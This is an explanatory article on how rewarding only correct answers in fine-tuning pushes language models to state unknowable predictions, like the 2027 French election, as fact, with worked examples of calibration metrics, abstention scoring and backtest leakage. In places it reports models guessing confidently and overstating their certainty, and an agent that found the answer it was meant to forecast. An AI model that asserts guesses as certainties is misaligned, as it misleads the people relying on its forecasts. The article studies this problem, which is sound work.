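# How fine-tuning for factual accuracy alone affects calibration on unknowable predictions

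## What counts as something a model cannot know?

An unknowable prediction is a claim about an outcome that the information available at the time of asking cannot settle, such as next year's election result or the roll of a fair die. People increasingly ask large language models for such predictions, including whether a price will rise or how a trial will end. Whether or not a model's answer turns out to be right, it can express more confidence than the evidence supports. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. If a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 70% probability to each of many claims, about 70% of them come true.

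Developers often improve a model by rewarding only correct answers. This may teach the model to state unknowable predictions as facts. Whether it does depends on what happens in training and on the kind of uncertainty the question involves.

### How developers train a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and the model learns the patterns in them over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as an approximation to the distribution of its training text. A base model has therefore learned what people write, which only partly overlaps with what is true.

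Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with the answers the developer wants, so that it learns to produce similar replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer, as it can in maths or programming, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

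Accuracy-only fine-tuning is any version of these later stages in which only correctness counts. In reinforcement learning, it means a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes this as the standard design for short factual questions. Under this design, an expression of uncertainty gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, but a data set of only questions with definite answers has a similar gap, since none of its examples shows the reply "I don't know".

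### Five reasons for not knowing

One example is the question "Who will win the French presidential election of 2027?" The first round is on 18 April and the runoff on 2 May. With small changes to the question, a model might be unable to answer for quite different reasons.

Models never learn some facts that are on the public record. For example, the training text may mention which candidate came first in a particular village in the 2022 election only once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model can't work out facts like these because they follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of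 birthday facts wrong.

Other facts are unknown to a model because they postdate its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a documentation page from the AI company Anthropic, gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026, so the model was about two months out of date at release. During that gap, Marine Le Pen's eligibility for the French presidential race was settled. At the end of June, Mediafax's *Sondaj prezidențiale Franța 2027* (2026) reported a poll with Jordan Bardella on 35% to 37% and Le Pen on 32%, both from the nationalist National Rally. A court was to rule on 7 July in a case that could have barred Le Pen from standing. By August, according to Sega's *Марин льо Пен доминира в проучванията за президентските избори във Франция* (2026), she had secured the right to run. Any newspaper reader could then answer whether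 she could stand, while a model with a June cutoff would have needed a web search.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) points out that anything after the last date in a model's training data is in the future for that model, even when the rest of the world has read about it. Researchers can therefore ask a model who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025 and grade the reply immediately, because they already know the answer (Yulia Svyrydenko). The exact boundary is uncertain for the Qwen3 models trained in the paper, which have no official cutoff and gave inconsistent dates when asked for one, most often October 2023 or June 2024.

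The 2027 French presidential election has not happened, so no search will find its winner, but there is plenty of information about who might win. The Rio Times' *Cannes Mayor Would Top Hard Left, Poll Says* (2026) gives the prices for 1 December 2026 on Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events. They implied a 45.5% chance for Le Pen, 26.6% for David Lisnard, the mayor of Cannes, and 14.5% for the hard-left leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon. Lisnard had polled near 9% in an Ifop survey in late October and reached 22% in the firm's next one, though in a scenario that made him the right's only candidate. The odds on an election keep changing as evidence comes in, until the votes are counted.

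Chance outcomes are a separate case. If the organisers of a televised debate toss a fair coin to decide whether Le Pen speaks first, neither polls nor a record of earlier debates will help predict the result. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), no additional context or training data allows a better prediction than 50% for a fair coin.

Finally, the question may be defective. "Who will win the election next year?" doesn't name a country, which the user can fix with one word. "How large will Emmanuel Macron's majority be in 2027?" rests on a false premise, since the French constitution bars him from a third consecutive term. Both questions are unanswerable as asked, but responding to them correctly has little to do with estimating probabilities, so a model that always notices a missing country may still be bad at judging how likely Le Pen is to win.

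### Ignorance and chance

Philosophers and statisticians distinguish between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more evidence, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and remains however much one learns. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces the terms to the Greek for knowledge and the Latin for a dice game. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates both with an unfamiliar coin. After a few tosses, you cannot tell whether it is slightly biased, though more tosses would help. Even if you were certain it was fair, you could not predict the next toss.

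An election seems to involve both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Many voters have already made up their minds, and a better poll would show how they plan to vote, but a scandal in the last week of the campaign is closer to a random event. The literature does not agree on how to classify uncertainty about the future. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) treats market movements and the weather as aleatoric. *Confidence over Time* (2026) treats "Where will the 2060 Olympics be held?" as a clear example of epistemic uncertainty because the answer is absent from the training data.

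Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose a learner knows that a coin either always lands heads or never does. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but almost zero if it means the number of hypotheses left. One school in their survey simply calls uncertainty epistemic if a practitioner intends to reduce it and aleatoric if not. This is arguably the most workable definition for predictions, since it ties the classification to a date. On 1 December 2026, nobody could remove the uncertainty about May 2027, whatever its source.

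The amount of a model's uncertainty also doesn't reveal its source. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may be unsure which word follows "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one right continuation (Sweden), and equally unsure what follows "Vänern is", which has many. To separate the cases, they ran the same text through a small model and a much larger one. Where the small model was unsure and the large one was confident, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to ignorance. A simple classifier that read only the small model's internal activations could then predict which cases were which, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. So models seem to represent the distinction to some extent. As the researchers acknowledge, however, their method gives anything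 the large model is also ignorant of the same label as chance. An undecided election would presumably get that label too.

An accuracy-only reward makes no use of any of this. Say a model can name an answer that has probability *p* of being right. Asserting it earns 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise:

average reward for asserting = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

average reward for abstaining = 0

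The expected reward doesn't depend on why the model is uncertain. A half-remembered fact, a close two-horse race and a coin toss, each with *p* = 0.5, all have an expected reward of 0.5. The model can learn to get the half-remembered fact right next time. It can't learn anything useful from the coin toss, but the reward still strengthens whichever reply happened to match. Chandak and colleagues raise a version of this problem with yes-or-no forecasting questions, where faulty reasoning still has an even chance of being rewarded.

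### An assertion, an abstention and a forecast

On 1 December 2026, a model with access to the news could have answered the question of who would win the French presidential election in at least three ways. It could have flatly asserted, "Marine Le Pen will win." It could have abstained by writing, "That has not been decided yet." Or it could have given a forecast, "Le Pen is the most likely winner, at about 45%." A reward based only on whether the named candidate won the runoff would give the forecast and the assertion the same score.

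Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, define a forecast as an answer together with a confidence between 0 and 1, given what the system could know up to its cutoff. They consider absolute certainty about an open event undesirable even when the prediction turns out to be right. Whoever hears the prediction has to act before the result is known, and "Le Pen will win" leaves out that bettors gave the other candidates a combined probability of more than half.

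A model can honestly say both "I can't know" and "about 60%" about the same event. The available information may not settle the outcome, but it can still make the outcome about 60% likely. *It's all in your head* argues that a probability always expresses a rational degree of belief, whether the doubt comes from ignorance or chance. A model whose data stop in June 2026 might put 60% on a National Rally victory, and a model that has read the December prices might put it lower. Both are honest if each number fits the information that model has. Calibration is a separate question of whether claims made at 60% come true about 60% of the time.

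Which reply is more useful depends on what the person needs it for. A company that must decide before May whether to invest in France gets more from "about 45%" than from "nobody knows", because abstaining discards the information in the polls and prices. Abstaining makes more sense for the 2060 Olympics, since giving some city a 2% chance would be little more informative than "I don't know". For the village result or the birthday, a model can help by admitting ignorance and suggesting that the person look it up, and for the election with no country, by asking which one they mean. For the fair coin, "nobody can know" and "50%" mean much the same.

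Researchers do not always distinguish abstentions from forecasts. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply that expresses uncertainty or caveats as an abstention, so the 45% forecast might well be counted as one.

### How two test sets sort unanswerable questions

Much of the evidence on whether models admit ignorance comes from two collections of questions published in 2023. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware. The team gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora, kept the 1,032 that three analysts all independently judged unanswerable, and added 2,337 similar questions with known answers. Their five classes come from a hand check of 100 unanswerable questions, so the share of questions in each class is a rough estimate. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and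 colleagues, 2023) introduced Known-Unknown Questions, or KUQ. Crowd workers wrote a question for an assigned class and explained why its answer is unknown. Three other judgements then confirmed the class by majority vote. KUQ contains 3,437 unknown questions, matched with 3,447 known ones.

| Test set | Class | Share of unanswerable questions | Example | About the future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
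| SelfAware | No scientific consensus | 25% | Are we alone in the universe, or will we find alien life? | In part |
| SelfAware | Imagination | 15% | The fastest form of transport in 2050 | Yes |
| SelfAware | Completely subjective | 27% | Would you rather go into space or the deep sea? | No |
| SelfAware | Too many variables | 10% | A savings sum that leaves the weekly spending open | No |
| SelfAware | Philosophical | 23% | How a god could be born from nothingness | No |
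| KUQ | Future unknown | 19.2% | The top-performing stock in 10 years | Yes |
| KUQ | Unsolved problem | 12.7% | A physics theory that explains everything | No |
| KUQ | Controversial | 19.7% | How to describe happiness | No |
| KUQ | False assumption | 15.1% | The next Olympic host if Detroit had not been chosen | Sometimes |
| KUQ | Counterfactual | 16.5% | What if the US had lost the Independence War? | Sometimes |
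| KUQ | Ambiguous | 16.8% | The exact weight of a watermelon | No |

Only "Imagination" and "Future unknown" are directly about the future, and each makes up less than a fifth of its collection. A model could therefore improve substantially on either test by learning to hedge on other questions, such as those about happiness and watermelons. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, classifies both sets as "model-agnostic" unknowns, meaning questions whose answers neither people nor models know. This excludes facts that people know but the model doesn't, such as a birthday it never learned or a court ruling it missed. Neither set has a class for pure chance.

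How replies are scored matters as much as how questions are sorted. Both teams compare a model's reply with a list of stock phrases that express uncertainty, and count the reply as uncertain if it is similar enough. A reply of "about 45%" gets credit only if the wording around it resembles one of those phrases, and a well-founded 45% scores no better than an unfounded 90% in the same wording. When Amayuelas and colleagues fine-tuned models on KUQ, the target reply to an unknown question was a statement that the answer may be unknown, with a reason. For many questions of the same kind, Yuan and colleagues would want a date or a number with a stated confidence. They use only questions that have since resolved, so that they can compare the prediction with the outcome. KUQ records no answer to its question about the best stock in ten years, although that question will eventually have one.

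## How is calibration measured when the outcome is still open?

On 1 December 2026, nobody could check whether 45% was the right probability for a Le Pen victory. The result in May won't settle it either, because a 45% chance is consistent with both a win and a loss. A single result can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. It can also make the worse forecaster look better. If Le Pen wins, a model that predicted her victory outright will seem more accurate than one that gave it a 45% chance.

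Miscalibration only shows up over many forecasts, so researchers score a model on questions whose answers they already know. They use the results to infer how much to trust its confidence on open questions.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to each of ten events, and six of them happen. A reliability diagram groups forecasts into bins of similar confidence and plots how often the events in each bin happened. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal, where frequency equals confidence. This model has a single point, at 90% confidence and 60% frequency, well below the diagonal.

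Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |frequency − average confidence|

With one bin, the expected calibration error is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls it "estimated calibration error" instead, because researchers calculate it from a sample.

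The Brier score skips the bins. If *q* is the probability given to an event, and *y* is 1 if it happened and 0 if not:

Brier score = average of (*q* − *y*)²

The model's 90% forecasts score 0.01 on each of the six events that happened and 0.81 on each of the four that didn't, for an average of 0.33. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the confident model does worse than one that claims no knowledge. Forecasting 60% every time scores 0.24. The 0.09 difference between 0.33 and 0.24 is the square of the 0.30 calibration gap. The remaining 0.24 comes from the uncertainty of the events and is the lowest score possible for a forecaster who gives all ten the same probability.

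The log score is harsher on confident mistakes:

log score = average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower scores are better in this form, though some papers reverse the sign. The Brier score and the log score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Some researchers also use them as training rewards for this reason.

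The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a reference, often someone who always gives the base rate (the overall frequency of the events, here 60%):

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

A score of zero means the forecasts were no better than the reference, and a negative score means they were worse. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the forecasts rank events. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. The table also includes a more discerning forecaster, who gives 80% to five of the questions and 40% to the other five.

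| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Log score | Brier skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.98 | −0.38 | 0.50 |
| 50% on all ten | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four happen), 40% on five (two happen) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

Lower is better in the first three columns of scores and higher is better in the last two.

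### What the scores miss

If six of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 60% chance has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though the forecasts don't distinguish between the events. Choosing 60% also takes hindsight, since nobody knew in advance that six would happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another who gives five front-runners 10% each, including the eventual pope, and everyone else about 0.5% is less well calibrated but much more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the second forecaster only slightly, at 0.0085 against 0.0099, because nearly all the questions are easy.

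Bins can also hide errors. *Calibrate* (2022) notes that overconfident and underconfident forecasts may cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model gives 81% to ten claims, of which nine are true, and 89% to ten others, of which eight are true. Both numbers are off by nine points, but in a bin from 80% to 90%, the average confidence is 85% and 85% of the claims are true.

AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE because it measures ranking but not calibration. A model that assigns 99% to everything that happens and 98% to everything that doesn't gets a perfect AUROC of 1, though it is very overconfident. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use the Brier score alongside AUROC because the Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration.

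However, Brier scores depend heavily on which questions are in the test, so a score of 0.1 on one test can't be compared directly with 0.1 on another. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even bets and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no skill on the even bets scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even bets scores about 0.1, which is lower and so looks better. With the log score, a single forecast of 100% that fails makes the average infinite. If some of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster can also improve its log score by avoiding extreme probabilities, even when it has good reason to give them.

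### How small samples mislead

If one fewer event had happened in the ten-question example, the 60% and 50% forecasts would have swapped order, because saying 60% every time would have scored 0.26 and saying 50% would still have scored 0.25. The evidence against the 90% model is stronger. If its forecasts were right and the events were independent, six or fewer of the ten would happen only about 1% of the time.

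ECE is especially unreliable in small samples because it counts chance gaps between forecasts and outcomes as errors, whichever direction they go. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 60% to events that have a 60% chance will have an average ECE of 0.12 over ten questions and about 0.04 over 100. Reducing the number of bins puts more forecasts in each but hides more miscalibration. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample size. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sample size and the number of bins.

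A large set of questions may also contain few independent outcomes. Hundreds of questions about French policy in late 2027 could all depend on who wins the presidential election that May. Paleka and colleagues make this point about the 2024 US election. A forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain, and bases every other answer on it, has about an even chance of an excellent score. A forecaster that honestly averages over both possibilities has almost no chance of matching that score. If developers test many models and pick the top scorer, they may well pick an overconfident one that got lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a different starting date, so that no single event determines the overall result.

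### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All of these scores need a probability, and researchers can get one from a language model in three ways. The first is to use the token probability of an answer. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. An answer's token probability is the probability the model gave to the tokens in it. The second is to use stated confidence, the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The third is to ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

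Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, compared stated confidence with answer frequency on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked each model for its best guess and a percentage for its confidence. All the models they plotted, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, were less accurate than they said they were. They then asked each question 100 times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the confidence. By this measure, o1-preview was roughly calibrated, with answer frequency close to accuracy.

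These questions all have known answers, so the plots don't directly measure calibration on forecasts. The team also kept only questions for which at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. This selection probably made the models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

Fine-tuning is one reason the measures disagree. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain that a model that puts 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time could reduce its training error by lowering that probability. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped replies with the same meaning and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while models with further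 training were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, calibration was still fairly good after supervised fine-tuning but much worse in a version with additional training on which of two replies people prefer. These were also answerable questions, about trivia and maths.

A reward for correct answers does not train a model's probabilities to match the chances of each outcome. If Le Pen is the favourite at 45%, a model would get the highest average reward by naming her every time. Her name would then appear in all 100 of 100 samples, with a token probability near 100%, and neither number would be an estimate of her chances. The model might still write "45%" if asked, but the reward would not have trained it to do so. For open events, token probability and answer frequency can therefore show how consistently a model gives an answer rather than how likely it estimates that answer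 to be.

Fine-tuning sometimes distorts the scale of a model's probabilities while preserving the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues studied models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The models' token probabilities seemed badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed this on three tests. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF also worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. In several closed models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability, but the results for Llama were mixed.

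Token probability can also be more informative than stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an accuracy-only reward on questions that required combining information from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model got 63% right. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by saying 100% every time. Token probability was just as overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC was 0.72, so it separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, which ECE alone would not show.

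The wording around an answer also affects its measured confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given to questions from four data sets, and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for both an answer and a confidence. Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability in the first case (an AUROC of 0.702 against 0.568) and worse in the second (0.702 against 0.757). Stated confidence is also sensitive to the prompt, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). Researchers who claim that fine-tuning harmed calibration therefore need to report how they measured confidence, and to use the same prompt before and after fine-tuning.

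### Models that give no number

If a model only answers or declines, researchers can't calculate its calibration, but they can check whether it abstains on the right questions.

abstention recall = correct abstentions ÷ all questions that call for abstention

abstention precision = correct abstentions ÷ all abstentions

Suppose 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 50, including 30 of those 40. Its recall is 75% (30 of 40) and its precision is 60% (30 of 50). A model that always abstains has a recall of 100%, so recall alone would reward over-refusal. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 67% for the first model and 57% for the one that always abstains. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain, uses F1 as its main measure. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because they found that precision was generally high.

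Measuring abstention also requires a rule for what counts as abstaining. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues use a small language model to classify replies, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. An error rate of 12% is large enough to hide a small difference between two models. The rules also vary between tests. Unlike Kirichenko and colleagues, Wei and colleagues mark a wrong answer as incorrect even if it is hedged.

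### Backtests and leaked answers

The most reliable way to test forecasts is to collect them before the events and wait. That can take months or years, so researchers often use backtests, in which a model predicts events that have already happened, using only information from before a chosen date. If later information leaks in, the test measures recall or search instead of foresight, and can hide the overconfidence researchers are looking for. Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence and would get six out of ten open questions right. If leaks give it the answers to three more, it gets nine right and appears perfectly calibrated.

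A question's inclusion in a test can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues use the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", asked as if in 2021 but graded in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could only be known in 2025 if it was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting data set had resolved early in this way. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of grading.

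Search is a bigger problem. Many forecasting systems rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later news, but websites update old pages and add links to new stories. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran Google searches on 393 resolved questions, with the cutoff set to the day each question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023.

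The team then tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 93 yes/no questions where the search had revealed the answer. When given only clean pages, the model had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than saying 50% every time. When given pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself, its score improved to 0.108. The same model had judged which pages were leaky, so it may have misread some of them the same way twice, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

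*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) shows how easily an AI agent can look up an outcome it is supposed to predict. An agent with ordinary search was asked to predict the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 23 January 2026, and it found the exact figure, 53,846.87, online. When a filter blocked later pages, the agent relied on an undated LinkedIn post and missed by about 264 points.

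Late reporting causes a subtler leak. If an event happens in March and a newspaper covers it in June, a question based on the article may seem to be about June, even though articles from April already contain the answer. To guard against this, Chandak and colleagues searched a fixed archive of news instead of the live web, and gave the model no articles from the last month before a question resolved. For their test questions, they also had a model with web search find the earliest date the answer was available, and kept only the 64% that resolved after May 2025. They did not do this for the training questions because of the cost, and they acknowledge that late reporting can still make some events easier to predict.

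The model's memory can also leak answers, since its stated knowledge cutoff is only approximate. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using the model's release date instead. A common check for leakage is whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than after. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, because a model's information is less out of date for events close to its cutoff. To separate this effect from memorisation, they look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one whose training data ended earlier.

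A faint memory of the outcome can distort the measurement nearly as much as a clear one. If a model with no such memory would give 60% to an event that did happen, its Brier score is 0.16 (lower is better). A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, cuts the score to 0.04, giving the model three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer.

### Checks that don't rely on the result alone

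Some researchers compare a model with human forecasters. Yuan and colleagues replace the 1 or 0 in the Brier score with a "gold confidence" based on the crowd's final forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website. This reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky result. However, the formula turns a crowd probability of 50% for the correct answer into a gold confidence of 0.5, and a probability of 100% into only 0.73, so a model that was also certain of the correct answer would lose points. The score also can't be calculated until the outcome is known, because it uses the crowd's probability for what actually happened. Comparing the model directly with market prices avoids this wait, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may have read the prices and copied them.

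Consistency checks can be run before the outcome is known. If a model gives Le Pen a 45% chance of winning and a 70% chance of not winning, at least one of those numbers is wrong, whatever happens in May. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that some of these checks correlate strongly with Brier scores across forecasters. They can identify a bad forecaster early, but passing them doesn't show that a forecaster is good. A model that gives Le Pen a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of not winning is consistent, but may still be far too confident.

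## Why does rewarding only correct answers favour guessing?

In most exams, a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, so a student loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their 2025 preprint. They mostly discuss test scoring, but the arithmetic is the same for a training reward.

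Under an accuracy-only reward, abstaining always earns 0. Some answer must be correct, and there are only finitely many plausible ones, so at least one has a nonzero chance of being right. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small the chance. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the model can still guess when the search finds nothing.

Training on these scores favours guessing over abstaining. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the replies that beat the group's average more likely. An abstention can never beat the average because it scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Say a model writes six different guesses and two abstentions. If one guess is right, it becomes more likely, while the wrong guesses and the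 abstentions become less likely. If all six are wrong, every reply scores 0 and nothing changes.

The proof assumes that the grader will accept at least one answer. The question "How large will Emmanuel Macron's majority be in 2027?" has no correct answer, so a made-up figure and an objection to the premise would both earn 0. Elections and dice rolls eventually have a correct answer, so the incentive to guess applies fully to them, even though nobody can know the answer when the model replies.

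Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

### When abstaining pays

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining still earns 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns:

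average reward for answering = *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L*

If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the expected score from answering is above zero only if the probability of being correct, *p*, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Suppose four candidates are equally likely to win an election. With no penalty, naming one of them earns 0.25 on average. With a penalty, it earns 0.25 − 0.75*L*, so abstaining is better if *L* is greater than 1/3. Answering is worthwhile only when *p* is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

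Some human exams have used the same rule. *Paper close reading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the SAT, the American college entrance test, which until 2016 deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. That penalty sets the threshold at 20%, the chance of guessing correctly among five options. For the two OpenAI models, any penalty above about 0.08 points would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

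A penalty for wrong answers affects whether a model answers, but not how confidently it words the answer. With a penalty of 1, "Le Pen will win" loses 0.10 on average if her chance is 45%, so the model does better to abstain. If her chance were 60%, "Le Pen will win" and "Le Pen has a 60% chance" would both earn 0.20 on average, so the model would still have no reason to express its uncertainty.

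### Why a model settles on one answer

Now suppose an election has two candidates, with chances of 60% and 40%, and a model names the favourite in a share *x* of its replies. Under an accuracy-only reward:

average reward = 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*

If the model names each candidate in proportion to its chance of winning, *x* is 0.6 and the average reward is 0.52. If it always names the favourite, the reward is 0.60. The reward keeps rising until *x* = 1, so naming the favourite every time beats any mixture. The same holds for a 51/49 race, although the gain is tiny. Repeated samples would then all give the same name, making the model look certain about what was nearly a coin toss. An error penalty doesn't prevent this, because each name still has a fixed average reward, and the model does best by always giving the name with the highest one or by always abstaining.

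Many developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, which limits the collapse. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) write the strength of this penalty as 1/*β* in *The Invisible Leash?*. The best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by *e* to the power of *β* times the difference in their average rewards. If the model starts by naming the favourite 60% of the time, a *β* of 10 raises that to 92%, and a *β* of 50 raises it to more than 99.9%.

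Wu and colleagues also measured how concentrated a model's answers become. They sampled 32 replies to each maths question and calculated the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when all the replies agree and higher when they are more spread out. In every comparison, the model trained with verifiable rewards had lower entropy than its starting model. For the ProRL model, entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Some of the drop reflects this improvement, since replies to a maths question should converge as more of them become correct. The comparisons are also between complete training recipes, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward. ProRL's uncertainty about each next token rose slightly over the same training, so a model's final answers can become less varied even when its wording does not.

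A model may settle on an answer that isn't the most likely to be correct. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a toy model with three equally correct answers, where nearly all the probability ended up on the one it had initially preferred. Answers the model gives more often have more chances to earn a reward, so a small initial preference grows. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that when a base model rarely finds the correct answer, training tends to reinforce its most confident response, even if that response is wrong. When two candidates are equally likely to win an election, a model might therefore settle on whichever one it named more often before training.

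### What happens to stated confidence

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't directly affect the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward by the values it assigns to correct and wrong answers at each stated confidence *c*. An accuracy-only reward assigns 1 and 0 whatever *c* is, so writing "10%" after every answer gets the same reward as writing "99%".

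Tan and colleagues found that models trained on accuracy alone were the most overconfident. They trained three small open models on maths problems and on questions about supplied texts, and compared an accuracy-only reward with seven rewards that also depended on stated confidence. The pattern held across models and data sets, except in one set of runs where many replies were badly formatted. All the questions had definite answers, so the study did not test forecasts. It also doesn't show whether the accuracy-only reward created the overconfidence or merely failed to remove it.

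*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers some evidence that stated confidence stays concentrated on a few values the model already favoured before reinforcement learning, even when the reward includes calibration. A model that almost always writes "95%" rarely tries "40%", so it has little chance to learn that "40%" would score better. With an accuracy-only reward, "40%" wouldn't score better, because the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration doesn't emerge from a correctness reward and that developers have to train for it.

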